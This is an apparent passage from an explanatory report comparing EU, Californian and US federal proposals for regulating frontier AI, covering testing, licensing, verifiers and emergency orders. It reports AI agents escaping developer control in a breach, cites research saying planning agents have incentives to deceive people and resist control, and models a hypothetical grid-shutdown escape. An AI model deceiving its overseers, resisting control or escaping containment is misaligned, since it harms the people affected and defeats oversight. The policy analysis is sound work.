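The European Union's AI Act of 2024 prohibits some uses of AI outright, including social scoring and most systems that infer employees' emotions at work. An employer that installs such a system commits a violation even if no employee is harmed. Other bans depend on danger, such as the ban on manipulative systems, which applies only if the system causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to. Fines for banned uses can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

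The Act permits "high-risk" uses, such as screening job applicants or deciding who gets credit, but the provider must complete a conformity assessment before sale. A company that develops software to rank applicants, for example, must manage the risks, check its training data, keep logs, provide for human oversight and test the software's accuracy. It then signs a declaration that the software complies and registers the software.

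Unlike in drug approval, the company itself carries out the assessment for most high-risk uses under the EU AI Act. The remaining risk must be "acceptable", but the Act sets no numerical limit. If a system presents a risk despite meeting all the requirements, a national authority can later order changes to it or its withdrawal, a power that goes further than SB 53.

Most of the high-risk duties were due to start on 2 August 2026. Earlier that year the EU postponed them to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices. One reason was that the technical standards that companies would use to show compliance were not ready. The same changes banned AI systems that generate sexual images of people without their consent, from 2 December 2026.

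Separate duties apply to general-purpose models, which can perform many different tasks. The Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the threshold in SB 1047. The provider of such a model must run tests that include simulated attacks, assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. These duties began in August 2025, but the European Commission has had the power to enforce them, including by fines, only since 2 August 2026, four months ago.

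Fines for these providers can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The Commission must show that the provider acted intentionally or negligently, but not that the model injured anyone. For the company with $20 billion in revenue, the maximum would be $600 million, compared with $1 million per violation in California. The Commission can also order a company to restrict or withdraw a model. Victims who want compensation must rely on other laws, such as the EU's directive on defective products.

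The duty to mitigate risks comes closer to regulating danger than anything in SB 53. But a provider can argue that it took all the mitigation measures known to work, and the Commission would then have to identify a reasonable measure that it missed. These duties may not apply to a model used only inside the company, because the Act's preamble generally excludes purely internal uses that are not essential to a product or service and do not affect people's rights.

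### The danger, the paperwork and the lie

Under SB 53, a company can lawfully release a model that might kill thousands of people. For example, its framework might promise a set of tests and a decision by senior managers. If the tests cannot show how likely a catastrophe is and the managers approve the release anyway, the company owes no penalty as long as it followed the framework and published an accurate account of all this.

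| Law | Can the state penalise the dangerous release itself? | Missing paperwork? | Lies? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, as passed but vetoed | Yes, but only after harm or if the danger is imminent | Yes, on the same condition | Yes, with limits |
| SB 53 | No | Yes | Yes |
| RAISE Act, as first passed | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| RAISE Act, from January 2027 | No | Yes | Yes |
| EU AI Act, models with systemic risk | Partly, through the duty to mitigate risks | Yes | Yes, if the company misleads the Commission |

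A company also has a reason to promise little in its framework. If it promises not to release a model above a certain level of risk, doing so breaks the law, but if it promises only to consider the risk carefully, the attorney general will find it hard to prove a violation.

Defenders of these duties can answer that a state can prove when a company violates them. The attorney general needs only the company's framework and records to show that it skipped a promised test, and that proof is much the same whether or not the model can be verified. Showing that a model poses an unreasonable risk would require evidence about a probability that nobody can measure.

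This is a good argument for punishing lies and missing documents. It is less convincing for punishing companies that break their own frameworks, since the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex was about what OpenAI's words meant. Lawmakers could reduce the problem by specifying some of what a framework contains, such as a test that every company must run and a result that rules out release. They would then have to choose the test, and Anthropic said in 2024 that lawmakers did not know enough to do that.

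Disclosure may also help lawmakers write better rules later. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) presents SB 53 as a response to an evidence dilemma, in which governments may entrench ineffective policies if they act too early or leave people exposed to serious risks if they wait. Under the law, companies design their own precautions and disclose evidence about them, and public bodies check the companies' claims. This works only if companies must disclose important incidents. After the Hugging Face breach, much of the public evidence came from companies that chose to publish it.

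### The ASSURE Act

On 7 December 2026 Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan introduced the AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement (ASSURE) Act, or AB 1, to strengthen SB 53. Her office's *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act* (2026) says it is unclear whether any incident in the past year, including the Hugging Face breach, met SB 53's threshold for reporting. The bill would require developers to report loss-of-control incidents like those of that summer within 24 hours, or within one hour if lives were at imminent risk.

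Developers would also have to assess their most advanced models for catastrophic risk before using them internally and before releasing them. This requirement would cover internal prototypes like the one behind most of the Hugging Face breach.

The state would assign evaluators to work inside companies that spend more than $100 million a year on research and development for their most advanced models. The evaluators could see whether the company ran the tests it promised and what its staff knew about a danger, though they could not make an unverifiable model verifiable. An evaluator at OpenAI might have told the state about the warning signs of late May, weeks before the breach. The attorney general could also use the evaluators' evidence to show that a company was aware of a risk, which is necessary to prove recklessness.

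California's Office of Emergency Services could issue emergency orders to contain a critical safety incident or obtain information about one. It would not have to wait for an injury, but it could order containment only after something had gone wrong. This power is narrower than the one in SB 1047, which would have let a court grant an injunction because of the risk alone.

Attorney General Rob Bonta is sponsoring the bill, according to *RTFB* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Mowshowitz supports the bill and describes it as SB 53 with embedded evaluators and "actual enforcement". Bonta is also sponsoring SB 27, which would limit how much computing power companies can devote to using AI for AI research. A company could break that limit even if none of its models were dangerous.

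One of more than a dozen AI bills that legislators introduced that day would impose criminal penalties on developers whose systems escape human control, according to Focal News' *California Lawmakers Open Session with Sweeping AI Safety Bills* (2026). If the offence requires an escape, luck would again partly determine which developers are punished.

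## US federal proposals: tests, licences and bans before release

Some academics want governments to go further than the release bans that California and New York considered and abandoned. Members of Congress have proposed rules ranging from compulsory testing to criminal penalties for building superintelligent AI, but none of their bills had become law by December 2026.

### The academic case for forbidding first

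*Regulating advanced artificial agents* (Cohen, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) proposes banning companies from building certain AI systems at all. Its authors include Yoshua Bengio and the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield. The paper covers long-term planning agents, which choose actions by how well they serve a goal over a long period. Such an agent has an incentive to deceive people and resist their control, because people might stop it before it reaches the goal.

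A test reveals little about what an agent would do with a real chance to escape unless it gives the agent one, which is dangerous. Cohen and colleagues therefore expect tests to miss the danger in sufficiently capable agents. They conclude that developers "should not be permitted to build" such agents, and that governments should strictly control the resources needed to build them. Like the Ottawa Convention's ban on developing landmines, this rule would apply before anyone used the system.

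The Hugging Face breach supports only part of this argument. The agents misbehaved during a test, so testing did reveal the danger, but the test also damaged another company. The proposal leaves regulators to decide which agents are "sufficiently capable" without relying on safety tests, so they would probably have to use a rough measure such as computing power.

Gianclaudio Malgieri and Frank Pasquale, in *Licensing High-Risk Artificial Intelligence* (2024), would treat high-risk AI as unlawful until its developer shows that it is secure, accurate, appropriate to its purpose, non-discriminatory and open to correction. This burden is reasonable for many everyday harms. For example, a company selling software that screens job applicants can run several thousand applications through it and compare the rejection rates for men and women. But the rule may amount to a ban if developers must rule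 out a one-in-a-million catastrophe.

In *An FDA for AI?* (2024), Daniel Carpenter and Carson Ezell asked whether governments could copy drug approval, which requires a company to satisfy an authority before the first sale. They found several problems. An AI product is harder to define than a medicine, which has a fixed composition, because companies keep updating their models and customers connect them to other software. Some possible harms are too poorly understood to be given probabilities. Harms may also spread beyond a system's users, and several companies may share the work of building and adapting the system. Carpenter and Ezell did not rule out approval, and they thought better tests and experience with milder rules could solve some of these problems.

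*Certified Safe* (2024) is more favourable to approval, but lists measures that governments should pursue before applying it to the most advanced models. It notes that the FDA had approved more than 800 medical devices that use AI. Many of those devices do one narrow task, such as finding tumours in scans, and testers can compare the results with known diagnoses. Testers have no comparable set of known answers for most of what people might ask a general-purpose model to do.

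### The Hawley-Blumenthal bill: a test without a pass mark

In September 2025 Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (S. 2938). It would cover systems that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train. Their developers would have to take part in a testing programme run by the Department of Energy. If the department asked, they would also have to hand over their code, training data and model weights (the numbers that training adjusts). A developer that did not comply could not deploy its system.

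The fine for breaking either rule is at least $1 million a day, with no maximum. A company with annual revenue of $20 billion could afford the minimum indefinitely, but a court could set a higher fine.

The bill does not require systems to pass the federal tests before release, contrary to some press reports. The department would give each developer a report on the risks it found and recommend ways to contain them. A developer that had taken part and handed over what the department wanted could release its system the next day without breaking the bill's rules, even if the department had warned that the system might kill thousands of people. A developer that refused to hand over its weights would owe at least $1 million a day, even if its system was harmless.

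The bill's main purpose is to collect evidence for later laws. Within 360 days of enactment, the Secretary of Energy would have to recommend to Congress a permanent system of oversight, which could include licences. The Secretary would also have to develop options for preventing or managing superintelligence, such as nationalisation. The programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

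The bill's tests might produce much more evidence about minor failures than about catastrophes. They are supposed to measure the likelihood of "adverse AI incidents", which include any loss of control. The bill defines loss of control broadly enough to include a system behaving contrary to its instructions. A chatbot that writes 600 words when a user asked for 500 arguably fits that definition, and testers could easily measure how often this happens.

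The bill defines deployment as giving access to a system "outside the custody of the developer", which includes publishing it for anyone to download. A company can therefore use a system internally without deploying it, as OpenAI did before the July breach. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which campaigns against building superintelligence, supports the bill but regrets, in *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* (2025), that developers would not have to disclose anything before training a system or using it internally.

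The bill may reach further than MIRI suggests. Developers must take part and supply information, and a company becomes a developer under the bill once it takes steps to start a training run. The department could therefore argue that it may ask about a system the company has not released, but it could not stop the company from using that system internally.

### The FRONTIER Act: licences for the verifiers

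Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (2026) in July 2026. It would license the organisations that check AI companies, instead of licensing each model.

The bill's strictest duties would apply to companies with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending on AI development over the previous three years. Each would have to hire an independent verifier licensed by the Department of Commerce. Smaller developers of the most advanced models would have lighter duties, such as reporting safety incidents. Those that had spent at least $1 billion would also have to publish a safety framework, follow it and pay for a yearly audit.

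The verifier would judge whether the company had reduced catastrophic risk to an acceptable level. Under the bill, the level is acceptable if a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the likelihood and size of each. A catastrophic risk is a "foreseeable and material risk" that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm must come from a single incident of a listed kind, such as a model helping to make a weapon or escaping its developer's control.

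The assessment would work like this:

1. At least every six months, the verifier sends the company and the department a report on any weaknesses, with recommended corrections.
2. Within 14 days, the company tells the verifier what it has done or intends to do about them.
3. Within seven more days, the verifier gives its opinion on whether that is enough.
4. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company sends the department a summary that includes the verifier's opinion.

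A company that does not hire a verifier, refuses it access or skips one of these replies could face a penalty of up to $1 million a day for each violation. Failing to reach the acceptable level is not on the list of violations. If a verifier concludes that a model's risks outweigh its benefits, the company can keep selling the model as long as it sends in its replies on time. The department could make this harder by setting strict minimum requirements for safety frameworks, because a company that breaks its own framework also faces a penalty of up to $1 million a day.

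These duties cover risks from internal use as well as from release. The reporting rule is wider than California's because it covers any loss of control of a model, even without an injury. Under it, OpenAI would probably have had to report the July breach within 72 hours of having good reason to believe it had lost control.

### Emergency orders and ten years in prison

The FRONTIER Act's strongest provision would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". A verifier that finds such a risk would have to tell the Secretary within 72 hours.

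A provisional order takes effect as soon as the company receives it and lasts at most 45 days. The Secretary must normally give the company a chance to fix the problem first, but can skip this if there is no time. The company can demand a hearing, where the Secretary must show that "adequate evidence" supports the order. But the Secretary also decides the outcome and can choose the officer who conducts the hearing. A final order lasts up to 90 days and can be renewed. A court can overturn a final order only on limited grounds, such as that it is arbitrary or unlawful. Before the final order, courts can hear only constitutional challenges.

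The word "imminent" may limit this power less than it appears to. The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as "a present or impending catastrophic risk". Read literally, this requires only that the risk exist now, so the Secretary could act against a steady, low risk, such as a model that has been on sale for years without an accident but still presents a material risk. A company would reply that this reading makes "imminent" almost redundant, and that the Secretary can act only in an emergency.

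Anyone who breaks an order could pay up to $10 million for each day of each violation. A person who does so wilfully could also go to prison for up to ten years. A chief executive who ignored an order to shut down a model would commit this crime even if the model never hurt anyone. Releasing the model before the order would not be a crime under the bill, however dangerous the model was.

The bill would also stop states from imposing new obligations on AI developers about disclosing catastrophic risks, reporting incidents or submitting to outside checks. That would probably block the evaluators in California's proposed ASSURE Act and might displace much of SB 53. The word "new" gives states some room to argue that laws already in force survive. Ordinary tort law would remain because it doesn't single out AI developers.

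In *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* (2026), the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation welcomed the bill as better than an earlier draft but wanted further changes. Kelley (2026) reports in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* that Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat and one of the bill's sponsors, wanted to add rules on containing models after the July breach.

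### Duties of care, court orders and a ban

In September 2026 Senate negotiators discussed a bill that would let the Secretary of Commerce ask AI developers to prove they were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026). The negotiators included John Thune, the majority leader; Ted Cruz, the Republican chair of the Commerce Committee; and Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat. The draft would also let the government block models it considered unsafe and would override state AI laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026).

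A duty of care requires the developer to prove what it did, but not how its system will behave. The power to block unsafe models could be much stricter, depending on whether the government must prove a model unsafe or the developer must prove it safe.

Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the committee, published a separate set of principles in October. Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026) reports that, under her principles, NIST would set safety standards, the government and outside groups would test models continuously, and independent auditors would check compliance. The principles do not yet include penalties. Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, has a bill to create an AI Safety Board. An expert board might run better tests than a company would, but it would still need a rule for cases where the tests were inconclusive.

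Anthropic's own draft proposal would let a court block a release that imminently risks more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. This is close to the exception for imminent catastrophes that the company accepted in 2024. Someone who asks a court to stop an activity normally has to prove the danger, so a developer would usually win if nobody could measure the risk.

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September. It would ban superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, with criminal penalties, and would pause the development of advanced AI. Reason magazine objected in November that the bill would criminalise AI that already exists.

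Under such a ban, a prosecutor has to prove what a system can do instead of how often it will fail. A single successful demonstration proves that a system has an ability, but a company still can't use tests to be sure that its system lacks a forbidden trait.

### One developer under every proposal

Suppose a company with $20 billion in revenue has built a model that carries out long research projects. Its engineers fear that the model could escape their control and shut down a power grid, which would kill about 1,000 people. They have run three million trials without an escape, and customers would run two million similar projects a year. By the rule of three:

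3 ÷ 3,000,000 = 1 escape per million projects, at most

2,000,000 × 0.000001 = 2 escapes a year, at most

With 95% confidence, the model would therefore kill between zero and 2,000 people a year on average, assuming the tests resemble real use. The company also expects the research to save 500 lives a year.

Under the FRONTIER Act, the verifier must compare these benefits and risks. The benefits outweigh the risks if the model escapes less than once every two years on average, or once in four million projects. Showing such a low rate with 95% confidence would take 12 million trials without an escape, four times as many as the company has run.

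The verifier could instead use a best estimate of the escape rate. With no escapes to count, that estimate depends on what the verifier assumes before looking at the results. If the verifier assumes that every possible rate is equally likely, the estimate is one escape in three million projects. Another common starting assumption, the Jeffreys prior, gives more weight to rates near zero, and the estimate falls to one in six million.

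| Method | Estimated deaths a year | Lives saved a year | Do the benefits outweigh the risk? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% upper limit | 2,000 | 500 | No |
| Every rate equally likely at the start | About 667 | 500 | No |
| Jeffreys prior | About 333 | 500 | Yes |

The same test results can therefore lead one competent verifier to pass the company and another to fail it. Since the company chooses its verifier, it has a reason to prefer one that uses the Jeffreys prior. The department could prevent this by requiring every verifier to use the same method, but it would then have to decide how much doubt to accept.

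The next table shows what would happen to the same company under each proposal.

| Proposal | What would stop the release | Who must prove it | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen and colleagues | The model is a sufficiently capable planning agent | The regulator | If it is one, the company may not build it |
| Malgieri and Pasquale | The developer has not justified the model | The developer must prove the opposite | No release |
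| Hawley-Blumenthal bill | The developer did not take part in testing | The government | Release |
| FRONTIER Act, verifier's report | Nothing, even if the verifier objects | Nobody | Release |
| FRONTIER Act, emergency order | An imminent catastrophic risk | The Secretary of Commerce | Depends on the meaning of "imminent" |
| Senate talks, duty of care | A lack of reasonable precautions | The developer must prove the opposite, if asked | Release, if it took care |
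| Anthropic's draft | An imminent risk of mass casualties or damage | Probably whoever asks the court | Release |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | A forbidden trait | The prosecutor | Depends on what the model can do |

Only Malgieri and Pasquale's rule would keep the model off the market because the tests were inconclusive. The other proposals either depend on something easier to establish, such as whether the company took part in testing, or require the government to prove a danger that it can't measure. If the engineers had written that they thought an escape likely, though, the Secretary might rely on their reports to justify an emergency order.

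### Objections to requiring permission

Licensing may protect the largest companies from competition, because they can afford lawyers and auditors that a new company may not. The FRONTIER Act largely avoids this by reserving its most expensive duties for companies that have already spent $10 billion. But a smaller company with an equally dangerous model would need no verifier, although the Secretary could still use an emergency order against it. Governor Newsom objected to a similar gap in SB 1047. The Hawley-Blumenthal bill has no revenue threshold, so it would cover a new company that used enough computing power.

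Big companies may also influence the rules directly. Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026) reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, plans to campaign for strong state and federal rules. Representative Thomas Massie, a Kentucky Republican, responded that technology executives write the laws that govern them and fund the politicians who pass them. A company's support for a bill is a good reason to check what the bill would stop, though it doesn't prove that the bill is weak. Anthropic's draft would probably not stop the company in the example.

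Open models, whose weights are published, let universities and small companies study and adapt them, often at little cost, and a long approval process could end that. But a developer can't recall copies people have already downloaded. An emergency order under the FRONTIER Act would cover modified versions of a model, but it would bind only the developer, its affiliates and successors, and people who knowingly act together with them. Anyone else who had already downloaded the model could probably keep using it. Checks before release therefore matter more for open models than for those a company runs on its own servers.

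Opponents of a pause also argue that it would put the United States behind China. Amodei told critics that he would accept a verifiable worldwide pause that included China, but he thought one unlikely. In the meantime, he would have democracies control the pace of development through strong regulation and slow China by limiting chip exports and improving security at AI companies. That plan works only if those limits and security measures do slow China. The competition argument is strongest against a long national pause and weakest against the Hawley-Blumenthal bill, which does not let the government refuse a release. Even that bill could delay releases, though, because it sets no deadline for the tests.

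The hardest objection for supporters of licensing is that regulators can't verify these systems either, so they may block safe ones or approve dangerous ones. Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, have proposed regulatory markets, in which private regulators compete under government licence. Fathom, an organisation that promotes independent verification, argues that the FRONTIER Act would let competing verifiers improve their methods, and that the government could revoke a verifier's licence if its work proved unreliable in practice.

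Competition of this kind works well when mistakes show up quickly. If a verifier approves models that often leak passwords, the department will soon find out. But a verifier that approves a model with a one-in-a-million chance of disaster may look competent for years, and the department may learn of the mistake only when the disaster happens. The victims could rarely sue the verifier, because the bill protects licensed verifiers from claims over catastrophes unless they committed wilful misconduct.

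A regulator could require things that an inspector can check, as the negotiators of the cluster munitions treaty did. For the company in the example, these might include monitoring every project, limiting the number of customers and proving that staff can shut the model down within a minute. These measures could reduce deaths if an escape happened, but they would not show that the escape rate is low enough.

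### The White House accord

The White House has preferred voluntary standards to binding ones, and its September 2026 accord follows that approach. The accord did not need an act of Congress, so it could start sooner than a new law. Companies may also share more information when they do not expect a penalty for doing so.

The company in the example could release its model under a voluntary agreement, because no one would have the power to block it. Breaking a commitment would not in itself be an offence, though the FTC could act if the company had misled consumers with a public promise. Voluntary commitments are also least reliable when they matter most, because a company that delays a profitable model may lose customers to a competitor that doesn't.

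### The bills in December 2026

The Hawley-Blumenthal bill went to the Senate Commerce Committee in September 2025. A year later, the two senators were pressing congressional leaders for a vote on their AI bill (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). The FRONTIER Act, now H.R. 9925, went to two House committees on 23 July 2026 (LegiScan, 2026, *FRONTIER Act*). Subramanyam had hoped a committee would take it up in September.

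On 29 September, Everett and Gold reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (2026) that Cruz and Klobuchar had not agreed on a text. Cruz said any committee vote would have to wait until the weeks between the November election and the new Congress. Cantwell's principles and Anthropic's draft are not bills. Warner's proposal and the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act have not become law. In November, Casar named a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, as a priority for next year.

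The present Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and bills it has not passed will lapse. Democrats will then control both houses, which may help Cantwell's plan for mandatory standards. Newsweek reports that two Democrats and a Republican are forming a House caucus on AI safety. The states' record suggests that the milder bills have the best chance. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), found that the strictest state proposals failed, while modest ones close to what companies already did became law.
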